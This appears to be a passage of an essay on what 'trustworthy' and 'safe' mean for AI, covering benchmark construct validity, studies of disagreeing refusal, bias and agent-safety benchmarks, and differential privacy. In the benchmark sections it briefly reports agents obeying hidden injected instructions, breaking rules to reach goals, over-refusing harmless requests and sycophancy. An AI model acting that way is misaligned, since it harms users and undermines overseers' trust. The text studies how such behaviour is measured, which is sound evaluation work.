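An opponent can reject the first premise by saying that trusting a system means judging rationally how well it will perform, but then it is hard to say how a trustworthy system differs from a merely reliable one. Zanotti and colleagues instead treat trust in AI and trust between people as two distinct notions with a common core. They want "trustworthy AI" to cover the ethical choices in how people design and use a system, which "reliable" leaves out. A ranking tool might predict sales perfectly and still raise ethical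 questions if its designers chose to penalise parental leave. Separating the two notions answers Metzinger's logical point, because the first premise then applies only to trust between people. It does less to address Freiman's worry, since a customer who sees "trustworthy" on a label may still take the word in its human sense.

A simpler view reduces a machine's trustworthiness to performance and robustness, meaning that the machine does its job well and keeps doing so when conditions change. On this view, we require goodwill or responsiveness from people because a competent person can decide not to help, whereas a machine can't. Other properties, such as privacy, matter only where the job requires them. Software that transcribes court hearings does its job badly if it leaks what witnesses said, but a program that identifies styles in public art may have nothing to keep private.

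A ranking tool, however, can work well for the recruiter and badly for the applicants. Defenders of the simpler view could count fair treatment of applicants as part of the tool's job, but they would then have to decide what fair treatment is before they could measure performance. This would shorten the list of properties without resolving the disagreement about fairness.

*Rethinking Trust in Responsible AI*, a 2025 workshop paper by Tropmann-Frick, Gille and colleagues, proposes that we stop looking for one definition of trust and treat it as a "boundary concept", which different fields can use together while understanding it differently. Computer scientists tend to treat trust as a set of properties they can measure. Sociologists may see it as a way of acting without full information, and philosophers as a moral relationship that someone can betray. The proposal could help a team from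 several fields avoid misunderstanding one another, but it wouldn't help much with a certificate, whose readers need to know which meaning the certifier used.

### Where the dispute stands

Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, describe trust as reliance plus an "extra factor", such as goodwill or commitment, and find disagreement about both parts. Some philosophers think we need transparency to know that we can rely on an AI system. Others, called computational reliabilists, think an opaque system can be reliable and look for other signs of reliability, such as technical robustness and a good fit with scientific practice. If they are right, transparency is one possible source of evidence that a system is reliable. A rejected applicant could still want transparency in order to contest the decision.

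Some philosophers deny that AI can have the extra factor, while others credit AI systems with a minimal kind of agency. Another view is that trust in AI is really trust in the people who design it. An assessor who accepts that view should investigate the vendor as well as the tool.

Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding AI Trustworthiness*, found a similar division among researchers. They reviewed 43 papers from AIES and FAccT, two leading conferences on AI ethics, and identified seven themes in their accounts of trustworthiness. Some accounts based trustworthiness on transparency, and others on demonstrated reliability, whether or not anyone could see inside the system. Transparency appeared as a dimension of trustworthiness in 21 papers and safety in only three. This may partly reflect the choice of conferences, since the T in FAccT stands for "transparency".

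More worryingly, they found no explicit method for verifying or validating claims about trustworthiness in 34 of the 43 papers. They also found that researchers often confuse trust with trustworthiness, for example by asking users how much they trust a system or by counting how often users follow its advice. A persuasive chatbot could score very well on both measures while giving dangerous advice, such as telling people on insulin to skip breakfast.

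## Do tests with the same name measure the same thing?

Safety tests with the same name often measure different things. Suppose the pharmacy chain compares two models to find a safer one for its chatbot, using "refusal" benchmarks, which test whether a model turns down harmful requests. One benchmark may rank model A well above model B, while another ranks model B higher. One of the benchmarks may be badly made, or they may test different things under the same name.

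Regulators have the same problem. Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025) note in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* that several provisions of the EU AI Act rely on benchmarks, including the provisions for deciding which general-purpose models pose systemic risks. They reviewed about 100 publications that criticise benchmarks and found recurring complaints about construct validity, the degree to which evidence supports the claim that a test measures the concept it names.

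### Traits and methods

Psychologists faced this problem with tests of personality and intelligence. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, proposed checking a test in two ways. A test has convergent validity if its results agree with those of a different kind of test for the same thing. It has discriminant validity if its results agree less well with those of tests for other things. For example, a new thermometer should agree with an old one, and if it agreed better with a barometer, we would doubt that it measured temperature.

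Researchers usually express agreement between two tests as a correlation, a number from −1 to 1. It is near 1 when high scorers on one test also score high on the other, near 0 when the results are unrelated, and negative when high scorers on one tend to score low on the other.

Campbell and Fiske treat every test as a combination of the trait it is supposed to measure and a method, such as a questionnaire. The method also affects the scores. In a 1934 study, schoolchildren rated one another for courtesy and honesty and took a word-association test for the same traits.

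| Classmates' ratings of courtesy compared with | Correlation |
| --- | --- |
| classmates' ratings of honesty | 0.74 |
| word-association test of courtesy | 0.13 |
| word-association test of honesty | 0.06 |

Classmates' ratings of two different traits agreed closely, but their ratings of courtesy hardly agreed with the scores from a word-association test. Children may have given high ratings on every trait to classmates they liked. The test's courtesy scores also had a reliability of only 0.28, which means that two measurements made in almost the same way would barely agree, so the scores couldn't agree well with any other measure.

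A researcher who had seen only the 0.74 might have concluded that courteous children are honest. Campbell and Fiske therefore ask for at least two traits and at least two methods for each, and they look for four things:

1. Different methods for the same trait agree clearly better than chance.
2. They agree better than different methods for different traits do.
3. They also agree better than one method does across different traits.
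4. The traits relate to one another in the same pattern whichever method the researcher uses.

Published tests rarely met all four conditions. Some failed because they correlated too strongly with tests of something else. Three parts of a 1930s test of "social intelligence" correlated at only 0.23 to 0.31 with one another, but the part about sense of humour correlated at 0.48 with the comprehension part of an ordinary test of mental alertness. The scores did not support the idea that social intelligence was a separate ability.

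AI researchers can apply the same checks with models instead of schoolchildren. The traits are then concepts such as bias or refusal, and the methods include multiple-choice questions and open-ended questions whose answers another model grades.

### What benchmark makers say they measure

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Of these benchmarks, 78.2% came with a definition of what they tested, but the reviewers classed 47.8% of those definitions as contested because the concept being tested, such as "harmlessness", had many possible definitions or no clear one.

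On these figures, about 97 benchmarks had no definition and about 166 had a contested one, together nearly six in ten. A contested definition is still useful, because a buyer can see which meaning the makers chose. When a benchmark has no definition, the buyer has to infer the meaning from the questions.

In 61.2% of the benchmarks, the makers treated what they were testing as a combination of several abilities. Two such benchmarks could share a definition and still rank models differently if they weight those abilities differently. Makers compared their benchmark with others that test similar things in only 35.2% of cases, so a buyer usually can't learn from the original paper whether another test would give the same answer. They used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models in only 16.0% of cases.

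These percentages are approximate. A second reviewer checked 46 of the papers, and agreement between reviewers was 0.524, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The review covers only conference papers, so it leaves out tests that companies develop and use themselves.

A clear definition doesn't guarantee that a test measures only what it should. GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, also tests reading comprehension and arithmetic. Bean and colleagues consider it generally valid as a test of school maths, but are more cautious about treating its scores as evidence of logical reasoning. Some benchmarks also require a particular format, so a correct answer can lose marks for being in the wrong one.

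### Comparing 53 models

In the largest comparison so far, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They excluded four benchmarks on which the models hardly differed and four whose results depended too much on formatting. Because benchmark makers often describe their aims loosely, they grouped benchmarks with similar aims under labels such as "reasoning", "refusal" and "bias". They then compared how the benchmarks ranked the models.

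Among the safety benchmarks, correlations between tests in the same group varied widely for refusal, bias and safety detection (recognising unsafe content), and many were close to zero or negative. A buyer might therefore have chosen a very different model by using another test in the same group.

Tests of ability had the opposite problem. Reasoning benchmarks ranked models fairly consistently, but their rankings often matched those of knowledge benchmarks just as well. These rankings therefore give little evidence that the two sets of tests measure different abilities. Knowledge and reasoning may still be different, since larger models may simply have more of both, much as older children tend to be both taller and better at spelling.

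**A bias test that tracks reasoning.** BBQ is a widely used test of social bias. One of its questions says that Maria and John often go to the gym together, and asks who is strong. The correct answer is that we can't tell. A model that associates strength with men may choose John, but so may a model that reasons poorly. On average, the ranking of models by BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23).

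BBQ also produces a bias score, but developers more often report accuracy. In recent model releases, BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result. A company could therefore improve its published bias result by making its model better at identifying when a passage doesn't answer the question. That would be a real improvement, but a reader might conclude that the model had become less prejudiced in other situations too.

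Desai and colleagues found that results for gender and race from the same benchmark agreed better than results for gender from different benchmarks. If the tests measured bias against particular groups, the results for gender should have agreed better. In the 1934 ratings, too, the method mattered more than the trait.

They also looked at benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal in three formats: multiple choice, free answers that must match a key, and free answers that another language model judges. They estimated how much a shared format and a shared concept each contributed to the similarity of two benchmarks' rankings. Both mattered, but format was the stronger predictor, with a coefficient of 0.275 compared with 0.138 for concept. When they distinguished only between benchmarks judged by a language model and all others, the coefficient rose to 0.526 for format and fell to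 −0.058 for concept.

The exact ratio therefore depends on how one classifies formats. The effects of format and concept are also hard to separate when benchmark makers haven't tried every concept in every format. But one refusal benchmark that used multiple-choice questions grouped with other multiple-choice tests rather than with free-answer refusal tests, which suggests that format has its own effect.

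**Refusal and over-refusal.** Tests for one pair of safety concepts did give different results. A model over-refuses when it turns down harmless requests, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. Models that did well on refusal tests tended to do badly on over-refusal tests, so neither score could replace the other. Benchmark makers had introduced over-refusal tests because a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on refusal tests.

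The two concepts are different even if most current models trade one off against the other. A model could do well on both tests by refusing only harmful requests, or badly on both by refusing requests at random. A strong negative correlation between the scores therefore need not mean that the tests measure two ends of one scale, from reckless to timid.

### One set of answers, five verdicts

Two benchmarks may give conflicting results because their questions differ or because their scoring methods differ. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) separated these causes. They gave the questions from five safety benchmarks to 13 open models, saved the answers, and ran all five benchmarks' scorers on every answer. Each scorer consists of a language model used as a judge and its instructions.

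All five benchmarks base their categories of harm on the usage policies of major AI providers, so one might expect similar verdicts. Here is how the scorers rated the same answers to the questions from one benchmark, ForbiddenQuestions:

| Scorer | What it treats as unsafe | Unsafe rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ForbiddenQuestions | giving some sort of answer | 97% |
| StrongREJECT | not refusing, and being specific and convincing | about 45% |
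| HarmEval | raising an ethical concern | about 35% |
| HEx-PHI | complying with a request to a degree that breaks policy | about 29% |
| JailbreakBench | giving specific harmful details | about 12% |

The models' behaviour can't explain these differences, because every scorer marked the same text. Some of the spread may come from a poor judge. The ForbiddenQuestions scorer uses a small, old language model and rated nearly everything unsafe, whatever the questions. Without that scorer, the rates still range from 12% to 45%. The study changed the instructions and the judges together, so it can't show how much each contributed to the spread.

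Across the whole experiment, changing the scorer moved the unsafe rate more than changing the questions did for eight of the 13 models. The median standard deviation of the unsafe rate was 0.155 when the scorer changed and 0.099 when the questions changed. Khan and Hadfield-Menell call the comparison suggestive because their sample is small.

A strict scorer and a lenient one may agree about which model is safer, but they can also rank the models in opposite orders, even if they differ only in how much detail makes an answer unsafe. Suppose two models each respond to 100 harmful requests. Model A explains a harmful method in general terms 30 times and gives step-by-step instructions twice. Model B gives general explanations 10 times and step-by-step instructions 8 times. If general explanations count as unsafe, A has 32 unsafe answers and B has 18, so B ranks as safer. If only step-by-step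 instructions count, A has 2 and B has 8, so A ranks as safer.

In the experiment, the safest and least safe models mostly kept their ranks, but the ranks of those in the middle changed. A model that developers had adapted for finance moved across nine of the 13 places, depending on the questions and scorer. A buyer who has already ruled out the obviously bad models is choosing among the ones that these tests rank least consistently.

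### Fraud and privacy

Agreement also depended on the kind of harm. For each kind, Khan and Hadfield-Menell compared the average correlation between different benchmarks for that harm with the average correlation between that harm and other harms within one benchmark. This comparison tests Campbell and Fiske's third condition.

| Harm | Same harm, different benchmarks | Different harms, same benchmark |
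| --- | --- | --- |
| Fraud | 0.842 | 0.813 |
| Privacy | 0.290 | 0.685 |

Fraud narrowly meets the condition. Different benchmarks rank models largely the same way on fraud, and these rankings are slightly more similar than a single benchmark's rankings for different harms. Because the margin is small, most of the similarity may reflect something more general, such as how readily a model complies with harmful requests of any kind. Three of the 13 models had also been altered to stop them refusing. These models should rank as unsafe for almost every harm, which would raise all the correlations.

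A model's privacy ranking on one benchmark predicts its rankings for other harms on that benchmark better than it predicts its privacy ranking on other benchmarks. The figures for hate, harassment and violence (0.387 and 0.719) and for political campaigning (0.372 and 0.759) are similar. Only four of the ten categories met the condition, three of them by less than 0.01. Khan and Hadfield-Menell describe this part of their work as exploratory.

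The answers that divided the scorers suggest why. When the question was how surveillance cameras or data breaches can reveal private information, some scorers penalised a substantial explanation, while others penalised an answer only if it gave usable steps. Scorers also disagreed about whether it was unsafe to reflect on how one might react to somebody collecting one's travel history without consent. It is easier to agree about a request for a fake invoice than about a request to explain surveillance, which could come from a stalker or from a journalist writing about the subject.

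Even so, the low figure for privacy doesn't prove that the concept is especially unclear. Khan and Hadfield-Menell matched categories by their labels, so one benchmark's "privacy" questions could be about hacking and another's about gossip.

### When the questions stay the same

Changing the form of an answer can also change a score. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested models on the same questions with and without a list of options. Without the options, measured safety was 4.8 percentage points higher on BBQ and 19.6 points higher on a test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The scoring also differed, with software reading the multiple-choice answers and a language model judging the free ones. The results therefore show the effect of the whole procedure, and don't establish whether models behave better when they answer freely.

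Some disagreements come from mistakes. Gringras tested the software that companies use to turn models into agents and found a gap of 48 percentage points between two products on a test of factual recall. Part of the marking program searched for a single capital letter, so when an answer began "I can determine that", it recorded option I. Correcting this mistake, which nobody would have found by thinking harder about what the test was supposed to measure, cut the gap to 15 points.

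### Agents and different kinds of danger

Agents can be unsafe in more ways than chatbots, since they can send emails or spend money. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on four agent-safety benchmarks. It measured overall agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 if every benchmark ranks the models the same way and 0 if there is no agreement. For the 11 models with complete data, W was 0.10. Four random rankings would give 0.25 on average, so the benchmarks agreed no better than chance.

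Some of the individual results are striking. The figures below are failure rates, so lower is safer.

| Model | AgentHarm: carries out harmful tasks | AgentDojo: obeys hidden instructions | ODCV-Bench: breaks rules to reach a goal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.12 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.24 |

Grok 4.20 was the least safe model on two of these benchmarks and the safest on the other, which is possible because they cover three different risks. AgentHarm, for example, covers users who ask for something harmful, while AgentDojo covers strangers who hide instructions in the material an agent reads. An agent that refuses harmful requests might still follow hidden instructions. These results are therefore a good reason not to reduce agent safety to one score, but weak evidence that tests of the same property disagree.

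The fourth benchmark, InjecAgent, also tests hidden instructions, but its scores were too similar to rank the models. Ten of the 11 models in the calculation never failed it, and the other failed once in 50 cases, so we can learn very little from its disagreement with AgentDojo. Within AgentDojo, results for four simulated settings, including banking and travel, were highly correlated (0.76 to 0.92). Measurements of agent safety can therefore be quite consistent when the danger and the method stay the same.

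*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows how small samples can mislead. Among the first seven models tested, those better at recognising harmless records of agents' behaviour tended to be more willing to carry out harmful tasks. The correlation between the two safety scores was −0.64, which looked like a trade-off. With 18 models, it was +0.02. When the researchers repeatedly picked seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

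The larger sample is also inconclusive, because the correlation ranged from −0.22 to +0.39 depending on which developer's models were left out.

They also found a weakness in how one benchmark calculates its main score. R-Judge asks models to say whether records of agents' behaviour are safe or unsafe, and reports an F1-score for spotting the unsafe ones. In the current version, 52.7% of the records are unsafe. A program that always answers "unsafe" therefore has a precision of 0.527 and a recall of 1, which gives

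$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.527 \times 1}{0.527 + 1} \approx 0.690$$

This beats five of the 21 models tested, although the program can't distinguish safe records from unsafe ones. Its balanced accuracy would be only 0.5.

In one comparison, however, AgentHarm agreed fairly well with a separate test of whether models give in to harmful requests when users try to trick them. After adjusting for the models' general knowledge, the correlation was 0.72, but the interval ran from 0.17 to 0.97, so the relationship could be weak or very strong. Because both tests concern harmful compliance, the result fits the idea that tests agree better when their targets are more closely matched.

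### Does one average say anything about a model?

Gringras also asked whether comparisons between models' average scores across several safety tests would stay the same with different tests and different software around the models. A generalisability coefficient measures this. It runs from 0, where differences between the averages give no information about how the models would compare under other conditions, to 1, where the comparison would not change.

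The estimate was 0.251, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 0.879. It was based on only five models, and reasonable changes to the analysis changed it substantially. Leaving out the sycophancy test gave 0.58, using the data before some exclusions gave 0.00, and using a method that could include a sixth model with incomplete results gave 0.37. The intervals for these three estimates also included zero.

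Khan and Hadfield-Menell cite this work, possibly in an earlier version, as reporting "near-zero" generalisability. The interval doesn't establish that, because it is compatible with both a useless average and a quite dependable one. Gringras concludes more carefully that the result doesn't support basing a decision to release a model on one combined score, but leaves open whether such a score could be dependable.

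In Gringras's results, the choice of benchmark explained 15.1% of the variation, while the choice of model explained 1.5%. Most of the benchmark effect arises because some benchmarks are harder than others, which needn't change the order of the models. Particular combinations of model and benchmark explained 1.9%, and this variation can affect rankings because it is about as large as the variation explained by the choice of model, though both are small.

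### Why do the tests disagree?

Campbell and Fiske list three possible reasons why two tests of a trait disagree. Both tests may be inadequate, one may measure something else, or the trait may not be a single thing. With small samples, the disagreement may also be due to chance.

Small samples probably explain the trade-off seen with seven models, and could explain much of the uncertainty about Gringras's average. They are a poor explanation of Desai and colleagues' results, because similar patterns appeared when the team analysed 27 older and 26 newer models separately.

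Flawed tests clearly explain some of the disagreement. The ForbiddenQuestions scorer labels nearly everything unsafe, BBQ accuracy partly measures reasoning, and a program can do well on R-Judge without reading anything. Better tests could fix these faults without anyone changing what they mean by "safe" or "biased".

Other disagreements would remain even with perfect instruments, because safety has several parts that needn't be correlated. Desai and colleagues mention the Apgar score, which combines five signs of a newborn's health, such as heartbeat and breathing. A baby can do well on one sign and badly on another. Low correlations between the signs don't make the score invalid, because they aren't meant to measure the same thing. Similarly, resisting hidden instructions and refusing harmful requests can both be parts of safety without being correlated. A benchmark that tests just one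 of them is misleading only if its name suggests that it tests both.

The remaining explanation is that the concept itself is unclear. The evidence here is harder to interpret because three kinds of unclarity could produce the same low correlation. The scorers that disagreed about surveillance cameras could have applied different cutoffs on an agreed scale of how much detail is dangerous, which would be vagueness. Their makers could also disagree about whether explaining a harmful method is wrong at all, which would make "unsafe" a contested concept. Or the makers could have been using the word for different things.

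Researchers could narrow this down by giving several scorers the same written definition and the same answers. If the scorers then agreed, the original disagreement probably came from different definitions. If they still disagreed, people could read the disputed answers to see whether they were real borderline cases or mistakes by the judge. Khan and Hadfield-Menell did some of this checking, but they left it to later work to separate the effects of judge, instructions and threshold.

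### What a correlation can't decide

Even perfect agreement wouldn't prove that two tests were valid, because they could share a fault. In the experiment with five scorers, three used the same judge model, GPT-4o mini. If that model always misclassified long refusals as dangerous answers, all three scorers could make the same error, and their agreement would look like evidence that they were right. This is why Campbell and Fiske want methods to be as independent as possible.

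A correlation between rankings also can't show whether any model is good enough. Two benchmarks could rank ten models in the same order even if all ten passed one benchmark and failed the other.

A high correlation does not show that two words have the same meaning, since different properties can occur together, as good documentation and good security may. Evidence of discriminant validity is never final, since researchers can show only that a test differs from the other tests they tried.

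The physicist Percy Bridgman held that, strictly speaking, each way of measuring defines its own concept, which should have its own name. On that view, the five scorers measure five different things, so their results can't conflict. Campbell and Fiske reject this for psychology at its current stage, because a researcher with only one method can't tell the effect of the trait from the effect of the method. But Bridgman's rule has some use for a buyer, because "Gave specific harmful details in 12% of answers" is much harder to misunderstand than "12% unsafe".

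Finally, the pharmacy can't learn from correlations between test scores which meaning of "safe" it needs. A model could get similar scores on every refusal benchmark without any of them detecting the breakfast answer, because the customer's question isn't a harmful request. To find out whether a test covers this danger, somebody at the pharmacy has to read the questions and the marking instructions.

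## Is a precise definition still about the same thing?

A café owner who promises "a warm room" may end up arguing with a customer about whether the room is warm. A promise of "at least 21 °C" can be checked with a thermometer, although the customer may still feel cold. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap called this kind of replacement *explication* and gave his fullest account of it in 1950. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explication* quotes his description of the task as "transforming a given more or less inexact concept into an exact one". Because the old concept is inexact, nobody can prove that the new one matches it perfectly.

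### Carnap's four criteria

Carnap thought a good replacement should meet four requirements to a sufficient degree. Pinder (2018), in *On Strawson's Critique of Explication as a Method in Philosophy*, explains them with Carnap's own example, the replacement of "warmer" by "temperature":

- **Similarity.** People can use the new concept in most cases where they used the old one. Things that feel warmer usually have a higher temperature.
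- **Exactness.** The new concept has explicit rules of use. For temperature, these rules refer to thermometers.
- **Fruitfulness.** The new concept helps people state general laws. Temperature appears in the law that relates the pressure and volume of a gas.
- **Simplicity.** The rules and laws are simple. Carnap gave this requirement the least weight.

Similarity is often the most controversial of the four criteria. A steel bench feels colder than a wooden one at the same temperature, so physicists have to give up some everyday judgements about warmth. Carnap accepted such losses if they brought enough benefit elsewhere. Zoologists, for instance, stopped counting whales as fish because excluding them helped their research. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology*, no replacement for a concept is the "correct" one, and several can coexist for different purposes.

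Scientific concepts have often developed from a yes-or-no form ("warm") to a comparison ("warmer than") and then to a number. Carnap didn't expect every concept to reach the last step. An assessor may do better to stop at a comparison such as "safer than the previous version" if any number for safety would be made up.

### Does a replacement change the subject?

P. F. Strawson objected in 1963 that replacing an everyday concept with a scientific one changes the subject without solving the philosophical problems that the everyday concept raises. He compared it to giving a physiology textbook to someone who says with a sigh that he wishes he understood the human heart.

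Pinder illustrates the objection with a plate that feels warm to Jessica and cold to Luke. Neither person seems mistaken, but a plate can't be both warm and cold, so it seems that it must be neither. If we talk only about temperature, the puzzle disappears, because a thermometer can show who is wrong. But we still don't know what was wrong with the original reasoning about warmth, or why it seemed convincing.

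Carnap replied to Strawson that ordinary language is like a pocketknife, useful for a hundred purposes but too crude for some. He argued that a bacteriologist who uses a microtome to cut very thin slices isn't avoiding the problem of how to use a pocketknife. Patrick Maher answered that the bacteriologist never had a question about pocketknives, whereas the philosopher Strawson describes does have a question about the everyday concept.

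Whether a precise definition changes the subject therefore depends on what somebody wanted to know. The astronomers who redefined "planet" in 2006, excluding Pluto, wanted to classify objects in the solar system, so they didn't need to explain what people had meant by the word. An engineer comparing two versions of the ranking tool can use the gap in interview rates without worrying about the other meanings of "fair". But if a rejected applicant asks whether the company treated her fairly, the company changes the subject by answering that the gap is under five points.

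W. V. Quine suggested testing a replacement concept by deciding which purposes of the old one we want to keep, then checking whether the new one serves them. For example, a fairness metric may help buyers compare tools but give applicants no way to challenge a decision. That is a defect only if the metric was meant to do both.

Strawson also considered replacements that stay close to the old concept. He thought they could help only if somebody explained how the two concepts differ, and that most of the help would come from this explanation. A philosopher might conclude that the exact definition is unnecessary, but an assessor still needs it to get repeatable results. The assessor should publish the explanation too, so that readers know where the score measures something different from what the ordinary word means.

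### Who chooses the purpose?

Philosophers now often treat explication as an early form of conceptual engineering, the attempt to assess and improve concepts rather than only describe them. Some conceptual engineering has political aims. *Carnapian explication and ameliorative analysis* (2020) compares Carnap's method with Sally Haslanger's, which revises concepts such as gender and race, and argues that both can serve social reform.

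If a replacement only has to serve a purpose, whoever chooses the purpose has a lot of influence over the definition. A company that wants to avoid lawsuits may define "fair" differently from a trade union that wants to help people who have been out of work for years. Both definitions could be exact and serve their purposes well.

Queloz (2022), in *Function-Based Conceptual Engineering and the Authority Problem*, asks why the people who use a concept should accept a conceptual engineer's version of it. He argues that greater precision is generally not a good enough reason unless those people already want precision. Otherwise, the engineer has to look at what the concept does for its users. A rejected applicant, for example, needs to see how a more precise term helps her, though statisticians may welcome the precision for its own sake.

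It may even be good that new concepts are hard to impose. In *Conceptual Engineering and the Politics of Implementation*, Queloz and Bieber argue that trying to remove this difficulty goes against the idea of liberal democratic politics. They make an exception for contexts such as professions that need to coordinate their concepts. By that reasoning, an association of auditors could tell its members how to calculate a "fairness gap", but it would have much less right to tell the public what to call fair.

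### Differential privacy

Privacy is a good test of Carnap's method because people mean many things by the word, and computer scientists have successfully replaced one of those meanings with an exact definition. Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced this definition, called differential privacy, in 2006. It requires the published result of an analysis to be almost equally likely whatever any one person's record contains.

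Let *M* be an analysis that includes some randomness, and let *D* and *D′* be two datasets that differ in only one person's record. *M* is ε-differentially private if

$$P[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \, P[M(D') \in S]$$

for every such pair of datasets and every set *S* of possible results. The parameter ε (epsilon) limits how much one record can change the probability of any result. A smaller ε gives more privacy.

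Suppose the pharmacy chain wants to know how many of 400 customers take antidepressants. Each customer secretly tosses a coin. If it lands heads, they answer truthfully. If it lands tails, they toss again and say "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. Customers who take antidepressants then say "yes" with probability 3/4, and the others with probability 1/4. The ratio is 3, so ε is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1.

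If 100 of the 400 customers take antidepressants, the pharmacy should expect 75 "yes" answers from them and 75 from the other 300. From the total of 150, it can estimate how many customers take them as 2 × (150 − 400/4) = 100, but a single "yes" doesn't prove that the customer takes them.

Suppose an insurer thinks there is a 10% chance that Paul, one of these customers, takes antidepressants, and then sees that he answered "yes". The table shows how much the insurer learns if the pharmacy changes the odds of a truthful answer.

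| ε | Chance that a recorded answer is true | Insurer's estimate for Paul after a "yes" | Typical error in the estimated total of 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 10.9% | about 200 |
| 1.1 | 75% | 25% | about 17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 94.3% | about 2 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 99.96% | about 0.1 |

With an ε of 0.1, the insurer learns almost nothing about Paul, and the pharmacy almost nothing about its customers. With an ε of 10, the survey is very accurate, but Paul has practically no protection. Both surveys are differentially private, so a company that advertises "differential privacy" without stating ε promises very little.

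The definition does well on Carnap's criteria. It is exact and fairly simple, and it is fruitful because people can prove general theorems about it. For example, if one analysis has an ε of 1 and another has an ε of 2, publishing both results gives an ε of at most 3. Nobody can weaken the guarantee by processing the published results, however much computing power they have.

Differential privacy only partly matches the ordinary idea of privacy. In an example Dwork has often used, a medical study shows that smoking causes cancer, and an insurer then raises a smoker's premium. The smoker is worse off, but differential privacy doesn't count this as a violation, because the study would have reached the same conclusion without his data. This seems right if privacy means that joining a study shouldn't expose anyone, but less right to someone who thinks insurers shouldn't guess about people's health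 at all.

### Privacy as appropriate flow

Helen Nissenbaum's theory of *contextual integrity* explains what such a person might be objecting to. On her account, privacy means that information flows in ways that suit the context it came from. To describe a flow, we state who sends the information, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind of information it is, and on what terms it is shared. It is appropriate for a doctor to send Paul's prescription to a pharmacist in confidence, but not for the pharmacist to sell it to Paul's employer.

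Meeting one definition does not guarantee meeting the other. The doctor's message respects contextual integrity but gives Paul no differential privacy, because it is meant to reveal exactly what he takes. Conversely, the pharmacy could sell employers an estimate of how many of their staff take antidepressants. This could satisfy differential privacy with a small ε and still be an inappropriate use of medical records.

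Someone also has to decide what counts as one record. If a developer trains a chatbot on customers' messages and protects each message with an ε of 0.5, but Paul mentions his illness in 20 messages, the guarantee for all 20 together weakens to an ε of 10. Protecting each person instead of each message would fix this, unless Paul's sister also wrote about his illness.

Defenders of differential privacy can reply that it is a tool for publishing statistics and doesn't have to capture everything people call privacy. That is a good answer to Strawson's objection as long as everyone knows the tool's purpose, but it is a poor defence of a company that calls a product "private" because one part of it satisfies the definition.

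### Filling in the blanks

Contextual integrity has blanks that people fill in for each case. We can define other properties the same way, by saying that a system has property *P* for purpose *X*, users *Y* and setting *Z*. Robustness is already relative to a domain and a tolerance. This approach handles context dependence well. An assessor can investigate the claim that "the chatbot is safe for answering questions about diet, for adults, on the pharmacy's website", whereas "the chatbot is safe" is hard to investigate.

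The form doesn't specify who fills in the blanks. Suppose the vendor writes that the chatbot is safe for healthy adults who want general advice. Its answer that people can skip breakfast doesn't conflict with this claim, because the claim doesn't cover customers on insulin. The claim may be true and exact, but those customers can still end up in hospital. The pharmacy knows who visits its website, so it should check *Y* against its customers before it accepts the claim.

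A value that suits one setting may also be wrong for another. An ε of 1 may be reasonable for a single survey, but if the pharmacy repeats the survey every week, the guarantee for a customer who always takes part weakens to an ε of 52 after a year. Similarly, a five-point gap between groups may be tolerable when rejected applicants can easily apply elsewhere, but not when a housing office controls the only affordable flats in town. People can easily copy "five points" from one policy to another without the reasons for choosing it.

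Adding detail can't solve this completely. A claim about one pharmacy's customers in one month may be very accurate, but another pharmacy can't use it without assuming its own customers are similar.

### What abstraction leaves out

In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (2019), Selbst and four colleagues argued more broadly that computer scientists often define fairness for a piece of software and ignore the people and institutions around it. One of the five "traps" they described is carrying a solution from one social setting to another where it doesn't fit.

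An assessor can also draw the boundary of the system too narrowly. Suppose the ranking tool passes 20 women and 20 men from equally large groups, and a recruiter then rejects eight of the women and two of the men. The tool has equal selection rates, but only 12 women get interviews, compared with 18 men. The definition was exact enough, so the assessor can correct the mistake by applying it to interviews instead of passes.

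It is harder to answer the criticism that mathematics can't capture the full meaning of fairness, which also depends on procedures and on people's ability to contest them. The company could count how many appeals it answers within a week, but this wouldn't show whether anybody considered them seriously. A defender of formal definitions can reply that every description leaves something out, even an interview with a rejected applicant. The reply works if the company uses the number as one piece of evidence. Selbst and colleagues want engineers to include people in the system they describe and to pay more attention to the design process, but they don't ask them to stop abstracting.

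### Goodhart's law

A definition can also fit its concept at first but stop fitting once people have a reason to score well on it. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down when governments use them for control. Goodhart's law now usually refers to the more general claim that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

For instance, the length of a chatbot's answers might be a fair sign of how thorough they are, until a company rewards its developers for longer answers. The developers can then make the chatbot pad its answers, so that length no longer indicates thoroughness.

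The law describes a tendency, and some definitions resist it better than others. A company can't get a small ε by making its analysis look private, because it needs a mathematical proof that covers every possible dataset. Even if it does only the minimum to satisfy the definition, customers still get the guarantee. But the company still has an incentive to use the choices the definition leaves open to weaken that guarantee, so it may set ε to 10 or protect single messages instead of people.

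### Should perplexity limit AI development?

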